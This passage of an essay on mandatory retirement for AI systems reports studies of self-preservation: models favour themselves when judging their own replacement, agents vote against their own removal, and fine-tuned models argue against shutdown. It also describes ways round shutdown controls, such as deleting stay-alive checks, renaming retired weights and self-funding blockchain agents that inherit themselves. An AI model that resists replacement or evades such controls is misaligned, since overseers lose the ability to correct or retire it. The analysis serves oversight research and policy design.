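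Storage can also give the agent something to lose. If the operator will delete it whether or not it resists, resisting might seem worthwhile even with a tiny chance of success. If the operator stores agents that leave quietly and deletes those that resist, this agent gains by resisting only if its chance of success is above 25%. A stored copy that nobody will restart doesn't change this calculation unless the agent values the existence of its weights for its own sake.

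The successor's goals matter more than storage. If the successor pursued almost the same goal and achieved 95 units, the loss would be only 5. An agent of this kind would readily give up its place to a system like itself but would be reluctant to do so for one that would change course, even though changing course is the reason for having a turnover rule.

It is uncertain how far current models fit this description. Models in staged tests have sometimes acted to avoid shutdown. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence from two studies of self-preservation as weakly positive. It concludes that the studies cannot yet distinguish a drive to keep running from simpler reactions to how the researchers set up the scenarios.

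### How models judge their own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looks for inconsistent advice instead of asking models whether they want to survive. It uses 1,000 generated scenarios in which someone must decide whether to replace one AI system with another. Each scenario lists both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the new system's average is higher by up to five percentage points. The model under test gives advice twice, once as the system in service and once as the proposed replacement.

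The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, but switching when it plays the new one. A model's advice should be the same in both roles if it depends only on the evidence.

Of the 23 models tested, 13 had a rate above 40%. The highest was 77.7%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%, compared with 20.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. The lowest rate was 3.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models often cited integration costs or operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they played the old system, but dismissed such costs when they played the new one.

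The bias was strongest when the two systems scored almost the same. Keeping the old system can be sensible then, because switching has costs, and models that judged the same scenarios from the outside also tended to keep it. But in the models with the highest rates of bias, advice differed from the outside view mainly when the model was in the role of the system facing replacement.

The researchers also added a sentence of context for one model, Qwen3-30B, in two versions:

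| Added context | Rate, standard version | Rate, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs, so most of the differences in the last column are uncertain. Even so, the standard version favoured itself in almost a third of scenarios after being instructed to accept replacement. The reasoning version's rate dropped when it learned that it was in an evaluation, so, as in the previous section, a low rate may partly reflect a model that has recognised the test.

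In a further test, Migliarini and colleagues described the old system as a known security risk that was more likely to produce malicious or vulnerable code. The rates still ranged from 31% to 78% across the six models, rising for three and falling for the other three.

These results do not prove that any model wants to survive. The prompts ask a model to speak for "your system", and some models may just argue for their assigned side, as a lawyer would. The paper acknowledges that its measure does not reveal motives. The motive matters little for a turnover rule, because the agency would get biased advice either way.

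When the trials used real test scores and product names, the bias favored models from the same product family. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but recommended Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger scores. An agency that asked its incumbent model to compare candidates could end up with another from the same family, which would be the most likely to keep the incumbent's errors.

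Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault. In the role of the old system, it agreed at least half the time to be replaced by nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores. A model that always agrees to be replaced is as useless an adviser as one that never does. If the agency wants a model's opinion on its replacement, it should ask the model in both roles and ignore the answer if it changes.

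Agents also resist removal when they can vote on it. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents share a fishery, write bills as short computer programs and preview each bill's effects before voting on it. When fish became too scarce to feed everyone, agents often proposed removing a member and then voted the bill down. In seven of the eight models tested, agents were more likely to support their own bill when the preview showed that it would remove someone else. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B approved their own bills 85% of the time when the bill removed a peer and 3% of the time when it removed the agent that wrote it.

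Rehm then reran the vote on one removal law from these games with different previews. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Most voters could describe the removal in their own words, so inattention explains only part of the gap. This supports passing a turnover rule well before anyone knows which system it will remove.

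### Rewards for leaving

Some countries and foundations try to make it easier for rulers to give up power. The United States has paid former presidents a pension since 1958, now roughly a quarter of a million dollars a year, and gives them an office and staff. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation offers a prize of $5 million, spread over ten years, to African leaders who governed well and left office when their terms ended. When Boris Yeltsin resigned as Russia's president in 1999, Vladimir Putin signed a decree the same day giving Yeltsin immunity from prosecution.

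There is little evidence that such rewards work. American presidents left on time for more than 150 years without a pension. The Ibrahim prize committee has found no winner in most years, and the leaders who did win might have left anyway. The prize is also small compared with what a corrupt ruler can take from an oil-rich country. The political scientist Alexander Baturo argues that presidents are more likely to try to outstay their limits when office makes them very rich and leaving puts that wealth or their freedom at risk. If so, protection from punishment probably matters more than a pension, but such protection can also deny a ruler's victims a trial.

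AI safety theorists have considered something similar to a pension. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference credits an agent, at shutdown, with exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing, so that it has no reason to resist. A smaller credit would leave the agent better off staying, and a larger one would give it a reason to cause its own shutdown.

AI companies can make the simpler promise to keep the old model's weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, records any preferences it has about future models, and keeps the transcript with the weights. The company does not promise to act on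 those preferences.

Anthropic gives four reasons. Some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and the company hopes that a less alarming retirement will make this less likely. Some users value particular models, and researchers still have things to learn from old ones. The reason the company considers most speculative is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic still retires models because the cost of keeping them available to the public rises roughly in line with their number, while storing their weights costs far less.

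When Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers about its retirement were generally neutral and included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then introduced early versions of both.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use it on the company's website, and others can apply for API access. In its interview, the model expressed interest in continuing to write about subjects it cared about, so the company gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them, and say they will veto content only for strong reasons. The company has not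 promised the same treatment for every model.

Anthropic acknowledges that context, a model's trust in the company, and its doubts about whether the interview is genuine can all bias its answers. The tests above are another reason for caution, because adding a single sentence could sharply change how a model judged its own replacement. The interviews also do not show whether the promises make later models safer. A future model can take account of a promise only if it learns of it, through training or instructions, and has some reason to believe it. None of the framings in the table above included a statement that the developer would keep the model's weights, so that would be a useful addition to the experiment.

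### Whether retirement can wrong an AI system

Whether anyone owes an outgoing AI system anything depends on whether it has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it. Philosophers disagree about what that requires. Some think it takes consciousness or the capacity to suffer, while others would accept lasting preferences or humanlike reasoning.

Suppose an AI system matters as much as a person. Ending it would then seem to need as strong a justification as ending a person's life. Fixing its lifespan before it starts running also raises a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. If a system with an expiry date is a different individual from the one the designer would otherwise have built, the date does not make that individual worse off, since without it that individual would not exist. If the designer instead adds an expiry date to a finished system,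 the same individual gets a shorter life and has grounds for complaint. Adding a few lines of shutdown code seems closer to the second case.

Someone who accepts this argument can still think it prudent to limit a system's lifespan. People who create a being with a person's moral standing take on a duty to keep it running, and if the system does not age, that duty might never end. An ageless ruler would also be hard to remove. The moral question is whether a benefit to everyone else can justify harming a system that has done nothing wrong.

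Whether storage answers the complaint depends on what the system is. If the weights are the individual, storage resembles a long sleep. If each running instance is an individual, keeping the weights does nothing for it, and the benefits agency already ends thousands of individuals every day when it closes finished claims. On that view, retirement adds little to a much larger moral problem. If what matters is a system's projects and relationships, storage helps only to the extent that someone is likely to restart the system while those projects and relationships still exist, because a system that is never restarted loses them just as it would if it were deleted.

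A developer that stores a retired model can restart it and try to make amends if later evidence shows that the model had interests, which is impossible after deletion.

Sceptics reply that the outgoing system has no interests at stake. Models learn from text by people who fear death, so they can produce fluent pleas for survival without having anything to lose. Researchers can also change the pleas at will. In Rehm's replayed votes, one sentence of framing raised agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, which seems too large a shift for a settled interest.

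That is good evidence against taking any one answer at face value. It is weaker evidence that nothing can go well or badly for the system, since people's stated wishes also change with how they are asked, and their fear of death matters even though evolution shaped it. The uncertainty justifies cheap precautions, such as keeping the weights and asking the system before retiring it. Expensive ones, such as running every old model forever, would need much better evidence.

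A turnover rule can avoid much of this dispute because it ends a system's tenure without requiring its deletion. A judge who has to retire at 75 lives on, and few people think a president has a right to a third term. If the benefits agency removes a model from its post and the developer keeps the weights, the strongest complaint left is that the model would have liked to go on deciding claims. Even if the model has moral standing, that complaint should carry little weight against 10,000 wrong refusals a year.

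### What AI agents wrote about ending agents

For *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who debated and voted on a text. The sessions used six families of models and produced 627 clauses.

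Ending an agent was the most common subject, with 86 clauses across 38 of the 40 sessions. Only 18 of those clauses specify who may end an agent, and 27 require due process or a judicial procedure without naming anyone to conduct it. Two fifths offer no test beyond the word "arbitrary", and only 17 name any concrete procedural step. Only ten sessions included a remedy for a wrongly ended agent, such as reinstatement.

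These clauses are poor evidence of the models' preferences, because the instructions pointed towards protection from arbitrary termination. They are better evidence of what the models can draft. Human constitutions have detailed provisions on courts, standards of proof and appeals, but the models mostly copied the language without setting up the institutions.

Most of the clauses seem to permit a fixed retirement date, though their wording is vague, because a fixed date is about the least arbitrary way to end a tenure. Others would obstruct a turnover rule. One would ban resetting an agent to an earlier state, or purging its memories, without its consent, except as an audited last resort. Under that clause, the benefits agency would need its agents' permission to clear a case memory full of wrong refusals.

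Ricaud and Galushko also point out that none of the clauses addresses whether an agent's consent still binds it after a reset. The restored agent does not remember agreeing and is, in some sense, a different agent. The same problem would affect any deal in which an outgoing system accepted retirement in exchange for a promise about its future.

A usable clause would have to fill the gaps. For the benefits agency, it could have the legislature set the date, allow the director to bring it forward after a failed exam, require the appeals office to hear any challenge from the supplier within thirty days, and require the developer to keep a copy of the weights. The supplier gets the right of challenge because it has a contract to defend and somebody who can answer questions about it.

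### Protection without a claim on power

Protections for an outgoing leader can leave him with power. When Augusto Pinochet stepped down as Chile's president in 1990, he stayed on as commander of the army for eight more years and then became a senator for life, under a constitution his own government had written. These arrangements made it easier for him to leave the presidency but also limited what his elected successors could do.

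An AI system could gain a similar hold without anyone intending it. Anthropic records what outgoing models say about the development and deployment of their successors. This is harmless in itself, but if the company began to treat those preferences as binding, each generation would help to choose the next. In its interview, Opus 3 said that it was "at peace" with retirement but hoped that its "spark" would endure in future models. If a developer granted that wish for every model, the inheritance rate would rise, and the models' mistakes might endure along with their better qualities.

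Obligations to old systems would also accumulate. Suppose the agency changes its model every three years and guarantees each retired one 5% of its computing budget to keep running. After thirty years, ten retired models would be using half the budget. If each also had a vote on the agency's guidelines, they would outvote the model in service ten to one, much like the rule of the dead over the living that Jefferson objected to. If the agency only stored the retired models' weights, they would use almost none of the budget and have no vote.

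Kolt warns against giving AI agents human motives to make them easier to govern. Fines deter only agents that value money, and confinement deters only agents that value their freedom. But an agent that values its own money has a conflict of interest when it handles someone else's, and one that values its own freedom has a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways to stop a misbehaving agent.

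*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on example answers that treated continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 conversations about events such as shutdown and replacement. The training carried over to these new situations, where the models argued from accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. In one conversation, which a separate judge model scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued its case openly but did not refuse or deceive.

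The model's arguments against being replaced can be true. The agency would lose the benefit of its staff's familiarity with the old model. An honest adviser would point this out, but so would a system trained to protect itself, so the agency should rely on its own record of handover costs rather than the model's account of them.

The opposite approach is to train models to accept their own end. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes doing this through fine-tuning, and predicts that such models would neither resist shutdown nor show the bias that Migliarini and colleagues measured. They would suit a turnover rule well, provided that they still defended good decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily defers to weaker systems, which suggests that a model can learn to defer too much, and an indifferent model might not warn the agency that the successor it had chosen was worse.

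The benefits agency has a reason to preserve its old model regardless of the model's moral status. If a seasonal worker appeals two years after a refusal, the appeals office may need to rerun the claim on the model that decided it, using the case memory from the day of the decision. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep a sealed copy of the weights, and the agency to keep a dated copy of the memory, until the last appeal is over. Staff should also interview the outgoing model, mainly to ask which rules it found ambiguous. It probably won't mention the summer wages rule, which it misread with full confidence, but it may point out other problems.

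The copy must stay out of service except for appeals and research. If the agency wants to use the old model to handle claims again, it should have to consider the model against new candidates on the same terms, and the model's earlier years in service should still count towards the limit.

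## Enforcing the rule

The benefits agency has now decided what to replace, when, and how to test the replacement. Someone still has to shut the old model down on the date set by statute, possibly against the wishes of a supplier or director who wants to keep it. The best evidence on whether people enforce such limits comes from presidents, who have tried to stay past their term limits in dozens of countries.

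### How presidents outstay their limits

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries with presidential term limits from 2000 onwards. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried. In all 60 attempts, the president changed the constitution, had judges reinterpret it or found a way around it, rather than simply ignoring it.

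| Main route | Attempts | How it works | How often it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | 40 | Legislators or voters lengthen or remove the limit | 40% |
| Court ruling | 6 | Judges decide that the limit does not apply | Once |
| Placeholder | 6 | A loyal successor takes the office and the old president goes on governing | About two thirds |
| New constitution | 5 | The president argues that terms under the old one do not count | Never |
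| Delayed election | 3 | The president cites instability and postpones the vote | About a third |

The last four rows rest on very few cases. According to *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, popular resistance defeated the great majority of the attempts that failed. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. In Zambia, Frederick Chiluba dropped his amendment the day before it was due in parliament because he realised it might lose. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop an attempt, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term in 2010. Judges had helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts.

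Counting attempts probably understates how well limits work. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted he had wanted to stay on, but he never tried because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues do not count him among the 60.

They also stress that a term limit is a bright-line rule, so anyone can see when a president breaks it. This matters if ordinary people do most of the enforcing, because they are unlikely to protest over a disputed reading of an administrative standard.

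Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians comply more readily with a term limit that lets them return after a period out of office. Vladimir Putin left the Russian presidency in 2008 under such a limit. He put Dmitry Medvedev in his place, kept control, and came back in 2012, so compliance can achieve little.

### El Salvador

El Salvador's constitution banned immediate re-election when Nayib Bukele became president in 2019. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025) describes how the ban failed. In 2021 Bukele's party won two thirds of the seats in the Legislative Assembly, then replaced all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber and the attorney general, who was investigating officials for corruption. The new judges ruled that Bukele could run again in 2024, and he won.

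Until January 2025, one Assembly in El Salvador had to approve a constitutional amendment and the next had to ratify it. That month, Bukele's lawmakers removed the second step. On 31 July they approved unlimited re-election at 8 p.m. and ratified it in a separate session two hours later. The measure passed 57 to 3 and also lengthened presidential terms from five years to six, according to the Associated Press's *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential reelection and extends terms to six years* (2025). Bukele registered on 19 November 2026 for the election on 28 February 2027, according to Veja's *Bukele busca 3º mandato após mudar regra que limitava reeleição* (2026). If he wins, he will stay in office until 2033, according to Reuters' *El Salvador's Bukele seeks party nod for third term after constitutional change* (2026).

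By July 2025, El Salvador's lawmakers had already removed the judges, the attorney general and the rule that a second Assembly must approve constitutional changes, so they needed only an evening to abolish the last protection, the presidential term limit. Outsiders mostly let it happen. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against Bukele's methods, complains that the Organization of American States never discussed it in its Permanent Council. The International Monetary Fund had a $1.4 billion agreement with the government, and the Fund's own review found that the government had not carried out the judicial reforms the Fund recommended.

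Popular resistance had defeated presidents elsewhere, but in El Salvador it had little discontent to draw on. Homicides have fallen sharply under Bukele, and Veja puts his support at between 55% and 70%. Salvadorans may be getting the president they want, but a term limit that gives way to popular incumbents removes only those whom voters would remove anyway.

Limits held where somebody outside the incumbent's control was able and willing to refuse to cooperate. An AI system needs computing power, data, money and legal authority, so the people who could refuse are those who supply them.

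### Withdrawing access

The supplier or a cloud company usually runs the model on its own machines, and the customer sends requests over the network. On the last day of the term, the company running the model stops answering requests. It can do this for all its customers at once, and the shutoff works regardless of how the model behaves.

Relying on the host to cut off an expired model fails if the customer has its own copy of the weights or can rent the same model from another host. It also fails if the host would rather continue, which is likely while the customer is paying. A host that can cut off an expired model can also cut off a current one during a price dispute, so the law has to specify both when the host must stop service and when it may not.

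### Permissions that expire

An AI agent in the benefits agency must present a credential to the payment system to make a payment. The credential is a digitally signed file that proves the agent may do so. If the credential has an end date, the payment system rejects it after that date, and no official has to revoke it. Websites already prove their identity with certificates that expire. Public web certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days, and the maximum will fall to 47 days in 2029.

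Expiring credentials limit an agent because the owners of the systems it uses can refuse it access once the credentials expire. A retired model running on somebody's laptop could still reason about claims, but it could not read the claimant database or move money.

The scheme fails if the agent can issue its own credentials, or if staff let the old model keep working under its successor's. It also tempts people to choose distant expiry dates, because expiry is inconvenient. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people on Britain's O2 network. An engineer who has dealt with such an outage will be inclined to give the next certificate a much later expiry date.

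Enforcement also requires knowing who is responsible for each agent. Hadfield and colleagues describe a registry, run by a third party, that ties each agent to a responsible person or company and gives it an identifier. Like a car's number plate, the identifier doesn't show the owner's name, but a stranger can ask the registry to trace it. An attached profile would list who authorised the agent and for what. Checking is optional, so a bank might require it and a shop might not. A turnover rule would also require the profile to include a start date and an end date.

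Registration binds only people who register their agents. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, suggests an incentive in a podcast interview, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). The law could cap the liability of anyone whose agent carries a proper label, and businesses could treat unlabelled agents with suspicion. Under the cap, however, victims of a labelled agent could recover less.

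### Shutdown by default

Human cells carry a programme for killing themselves, which biologists call apoptosis. A cell goes on living only while it keeps receiving chemical signals that hold the programme back. In 2005 Sterritt and Hinchey, in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, proposed building software agents the same way, an approach that later became known as apoptotic computing. In outline, it works like this:

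1. The designer gives the agent a routine that shuts it down unless a stay-alive signal keeps arriving.
2. The agent regularly reports to a supervising program, first that it is running (a heartbeat) and then how well it is running (a pulse).
3. While the reports and the agent's behaviour are satisfactory, the supervisor sends the stay-alive signal.
4. If the agent misbehaves, breaks or becomes obsolete, the supervisor stops sending it.
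5. The agent receives nothing and shuts down.

Their example was a planned NASA mission in which 1,000 tiny spacecraft would explore the asteroid belt. Coordinating craft would withdraw the signal from any worker that was damaged or caused trouble in the swarm, and call up a replacement. They would also withdraw it from craft whose batteries had worn out after months of recharging, which is close to mandatory retirement.

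The alternative is an explicit order to shut down, but a broken connection can block the order and leave a bad agent running. An agent that needs a stay-alive signal stops when the connection breaks. That is safer for everyone except those who depend on the agent, because an attacker can shut down a healthy system by blocking the signal. Sterritt and Hinchey avoid much of this problem by assuming a trusted private network, which space missions have but public agencies generally lack.

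The benefits agency would have to choose how long its agents may run without contact. With a one-hour limit, an agent system that has lost its permission would decide at most about 114 more claims, but any outage longer than an hour would close the agency. With a one-day limit, the agency would stay open through most outages, but a system without permission might decide about 2,700 claims.

The signal that permits a system to keep running must be dated and signed, or an operator could replay an old one. The check for the signal must also run where the operator cannot edit it. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can delete the code that waits for the signal, so the method binds only operators who cooperate or whose machines somebody else controls.

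A person also has to decide to send the stay-alive signal. Trains use a similar device, a pedal that the driver must hold down to keep the train moving. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall in Australia had a heart attack, the weight of his legs kept the pedal down, and the train derailed, killing seven people. A script that sends the signal every night would likewise keep the AI system running without anyone deciding that it should.

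### Limits on steps and running time

Old software agents can do harm even when nobody has tampered with them. Sterritt and Hinchey retell a story about a university that switched off a server and, a few years later, gave the server's name to a new computer. The new computer then received e-mail that had been waiting on other machines for up to three years. An agent delayed that long could deliver an obsolete software upgrade and still have valid credentials.

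To keep data from circulating on the internet indefinitely, each packet carries a number called its time to live. Every router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and the router that reaches zero discards it. Zittrain wants something similar for agents, which would stop after a set number of steps until a person restarted them. If an agent's label allowed a million steps, that would be a reason to ask what the agent was for. He worries about agents whose owners have lost interest in them. Someone could prepay for ten years of computing, or spend $500 on an agent that harasses an enemy online, and then forget about the agent while it keeps running.

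Step limits work on the internet because every router that forwards a packet lowers the packet's remaining count. An agent's steps run through many companies' software, and nothing requires those companies to keep a common count. Helpers could also multiply the steps allowed. If an agent with 1,000 steps may start ten helpers with 1,000 steps each, and the helpers may do the same for two more generations, the total comes to about 1.1 million steps. To prevent this, helpers would have to share their parent's allowance.

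How far anyone can enforce such a limit depends on who controls the environment in which the agents operate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings where several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The deploying organisation has less direct control in each successive setting. An agency can quickly impose a time limit on its own agents. On a shared platform it needs the other members to turn expired agents away, and on the open internet it depends on strangers to check the agents' labels.

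A step limit is also the wrong way to stop a model from misreading the law. A benefits agent might finish a claim in thirty steps and start afresh on the next one. It would then never reach a limit of 1,000, and the model could go on wrongly refusing seasonal workers for decades.

### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers want to build the limit into hardware. Each chip would have a secure component containing a counter and the public half of a regulator's signing key. The regulator would issue a signed licence for a certain amount of computing on that chip. The chip would check the signature, count down as it worked, and slow or stop when the licence ran out. It would not need an internet connection, and the licence would apply to whoever had the chip, including a buyer in another country.

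Chips already in use have no such counter and will run without a licence until they wear out. A government with physical possession of a chip and enough money might disable the counter. The bigger drawback for a turnover rule is that a licence covers computing in general. An operator with a valid licence could run a model that should have been retired years ago, unless the licence named the permitted model and the chip could check which model it was running.

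Licences would also concentrate power, because whoever held the signing key could shut down AI systems used by hospitals and ministries around the world. The keyholder would therefore need a term limit too.

### Copies beyond recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can download them, and no later decision removes the copies. Stolen weights present the same problem. A rule that requires deleting such a model will fail, but a rule can still end its tenure, because the payment system can reject its credentials and courts can treat its decisions as void. That is enough for a public office, though it does little to stop a private firm from using an old model in its own business, where no outsider has to accept the result.

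A retired system could also return under a new name. Most presidents who tried to rule through a placeholder failed, perhaps because the placeholder acted independently once in office. A renamed model, however, behaves exactly as it did before. Comparing the two files will catch a supplier only if it left the weights unchanged, since even a tiny adjustment produces a different file.

An examiner can check whether a new model is really the retired one by comparing their mistakes. Suppose two unrelated models each decide 2% of 10,000 old claims wrongly, or 200 claims. By chance, they would share about four errors. If the new model repeats 150 of the retired model's errors, it is very probably the same model or a close relative. Unrelated models can also share errors because they follow the same guidance. If both misread the rule on summer wages, for example, they would share about 100 errors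 for that reason alone. The examiner should therefore leave out errors caused by known misreadings, and treat a match as grounds for questioning the supplier.

The rule is hardest to enforce against agents on a blockchain, a record that thousands of computers maintain together so that no single operator can alter or halt it. An agent there can hold its own money, pay for its own computing and keep its keys in sealed hardware that even its creator cannot open. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes one such project, Spore.fun, whose agents have issued digital tokens to fund themselves and produced successor agents since 2024. An agent continues if its owner dies, and only freezes if its money runs out. Anyone can revive it decades later by topping up its account.

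Hu and Fangting then wrote an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, that requires each agent to have a human owner and a human heir, and looked for ways to defeat it. Attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. In the final round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, names the resulting fake human as its heir, and so inherits itself. Every repair needs a stricter identity check, which makes a fake identity more valuable. They played this out as a game with language models, so the exercise illustrates a weakness but doesn't show that any agent would exploit it.

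They expect the remaining control to lie with outside services. Exchanges can delist an agent's tokens, issuers of dollar-linked coins can freeze its balance, and data services can refuse its requests. Hadfield and colleagues also want limits on agents' access to ordinary payment systems, but they warn that agents shut out of those might move to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity checks. The agency can best protect itself by deciding before it starts that no public office may run on infrastructure that nobody can shut down.

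A country can enforce its rule more easily on foreign developers that want to do business there. Its law binds the hosts, banks and public buyers on its territory, so a foreign supplier that wants the agency's contract has to accept the agency's term. The law does not apply to systems that a foreign government uses itself.

### Why each side would rather keep its old system

Suppose two countries, A and B, each rely on an AI system to run their trade policy, and both systems are good and reaching the end of their terms. Each country starts with 10 points. A country that retires its system loses 2 points because the successor has to learn the job. If only one country retires its system, it loses another 2 points to the other country as business moves there. Both countries lose 3 points for each old system that stays, because its uncorrected errors spread through the markets and records they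 share. In each cell, country A's result comes first.

| | B retires its system | B keeps its system |
|---|---|---|
| **A retires its system** | 8, 8 | 3, 9 |
| **A keeps its system** | 9, 3 | 4, 4 |

A and B each score 1 point more by keeping their own system, whatever the other does. So both keep their systems and score 4 points each, although they would have scored 8 each if both had retired them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

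A penalty of more than 1 point for keeping an old system would change the outcome if violations were always detected. If only a quarter were detected, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points. The two countries also face the same choice again every few years. If each will go back to keeping old systems once it catches the other doing so, a country that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 4 in each later round. This deters cheating only if the cheating is detected reasonably soon.

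The numbers apply only if much of the harm falls on the neighbour. If a country lost more than 4 points from its own old system's mistakes, it would retire the system without any treaty. Competition can also encourage retirement. While new models keep improving quickly, a firm that keeps an old one falls behind, so nobody needs to force it to change. The dilemma becomes serious when progress slows, or when the old system's advantage comes from years of accumulated memory that a successor would not be allowed to use.

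### What an agreement would have to verify

The parties could ban old systems from existing or ban them from holding certain offices. Nobody could check the first ban, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year and gave every missile its own identification number, but missiles are large and can't be copied quickly.

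Offices are easier to inspect because they produce decisions. Each party would declare which system holds each office, when it started, and a fingerprint of its weights (a short number computed from the whole file). It would also log the system's inputs and outputs. Inspectors would pick past decisions at random and rerun them on the declared weights. If an operator secretly used its old system for 5% of decisions, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them.

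That one decision exposes the operator only if the two systems would have written something different. They usually would if the log includes the reasons for each decision, but might not if it records only "approved". The operator also has to log the random choices behind each answer, because otherwise even a rerun on the same system could differ. No government will hand its best model to a rival's inspectors, so the reruns would have to happen in the operator's building, on a machine that both sides have examined.

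Sampling cannot reveal an office that a party never declared. Running one model takes few chips compared with training it, so counting chips or measuring electricity would probably miss a hidden system. Staff who work alongside the system would know about it, which is a reason for any agreement to protect people who report violations. That source of information disappears if AI agents have replaced those staff.

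### When the enforcers are AI systems

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems loyal to the plotters would have obeyed, and Forethought sees this danger in automating a regime's supporters.

Enforcing a turnover rule raises a small version of the same problem. An AI auditor would cut off expired systems more reliably than many human inspectors, because it wouldn't take bribes or fear losing a pension. But if a government postponed the expiry date by a procedure like El Salvador's, the auditor would accept the new date and protect the system it had been about to remove. A human auditor might do the same, or might resign and tell a journalist.

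A designer could train the auditor to reject orders that break the rule. But someone would have to define those orders in advance, and El Salvador's changes fully complied with the amended procedure. An auditor that overrides its operators would also be hard to retire. Forethought suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise and give them the military power to enforce it. This might solve the two countries' dilemma, since neither could cheat. However, the joint enforcer would be harder to replace than any other incumbent, and any mistake in the compromise would be entrenched with it.

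It seems better to have AI systems do the checking and to require people only for the act that keeps an expired system running. Suppose five people each hold a key, and three must sign every month before the agents' credentials renew. A minister who wants to keep a model past its date must win over three of them. If each keyholder is unavailable in one month out of twenty, independently of the others, the group will fall short of three signatures about once every 70 years. A single keyholder would miss a signature about once every 20 months.

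Keyholders who rely on the incumbent's reports will tend to sign, so they need their own staff and a monitoring system from a different supplier. They must also be able to refuse without causing a disaster, which the wind-down arrangements make possible.

### The agency's enforcement clause

The legislature could write the following into the benefits agency's mandate.

1. **Term.** The model's term is three years or four million decisions, whichever ends first, and the agency may renew it once after an examination. All copies of the weights share the term, under whatever name.
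2. **Credentials.** The treasury issues the credentials that let agents read the claimant database, approve claims and refuse claims. No credential lasts longer than 31 days or beyond the end of the term. If no successor is ready, the wind-down rules apply, and the treasury renews only the credentials for reading and approving.
3. **Keyholders.** The treasury may issue a credential only after three of five keyholders have signed. The government, the opposition, the appeals office, the national auditor and the claimants' organisations choose one each. No keyholder may let software sign.
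4. **Supplier.** The supplier stops serving the model to the agency when the last credential expires, and no earlier.
5. **Register.** The agency publishes the model's start date, end date, fingerprint and running total of decisions, and the name of the official who answers for it. If that official leaves, the agency names another within seven days.
6. **Audit.** Each month, the national auditor reruns 100 random decisions on the declared weights. Before any new model starts, the auditor compares its errors with those of every retired one. If they match closely, the new model keeps the old model's start date unless the supplier can explain the match.
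7. **Void refusals.** Every decision letter states the model's end date. A refusal that an expired model issues has no legal effect, and the agency pays the claimant until a caseworker has decided the claim.
8. **Extensions.** A law that lengthens the term applies only to models that the agency installs after the next general election.

The rule on void refusals probably matters most. It gives every refused claimant a personal reason to check whether the model's term had ended before the refusal, and it makes an overstay expensive for the agency from the first day. As with presidential term limits, enforcement is easier because people can see that the term has ended without understanding the model.

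The rule on extensions is the weakest because a legislature that can pass it can also repeal it. El Salvador's lawmakers got past a similar delay even though it was in the constitution, but they needed a separate vote six months earlier. The keyholders, the auditor and the claimants' organisations would have that much warning, and a legislature could give them more by requiring a public hearing before any change to the clause.

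## How AI companies retire models today

The clause above lets a legislature decide when the benefits agency's model is retired, a decision the supplier makes today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all retire models frequently, and a supplier that kept a similar schedule would withdraw the agency's model well before a three-year term ended.

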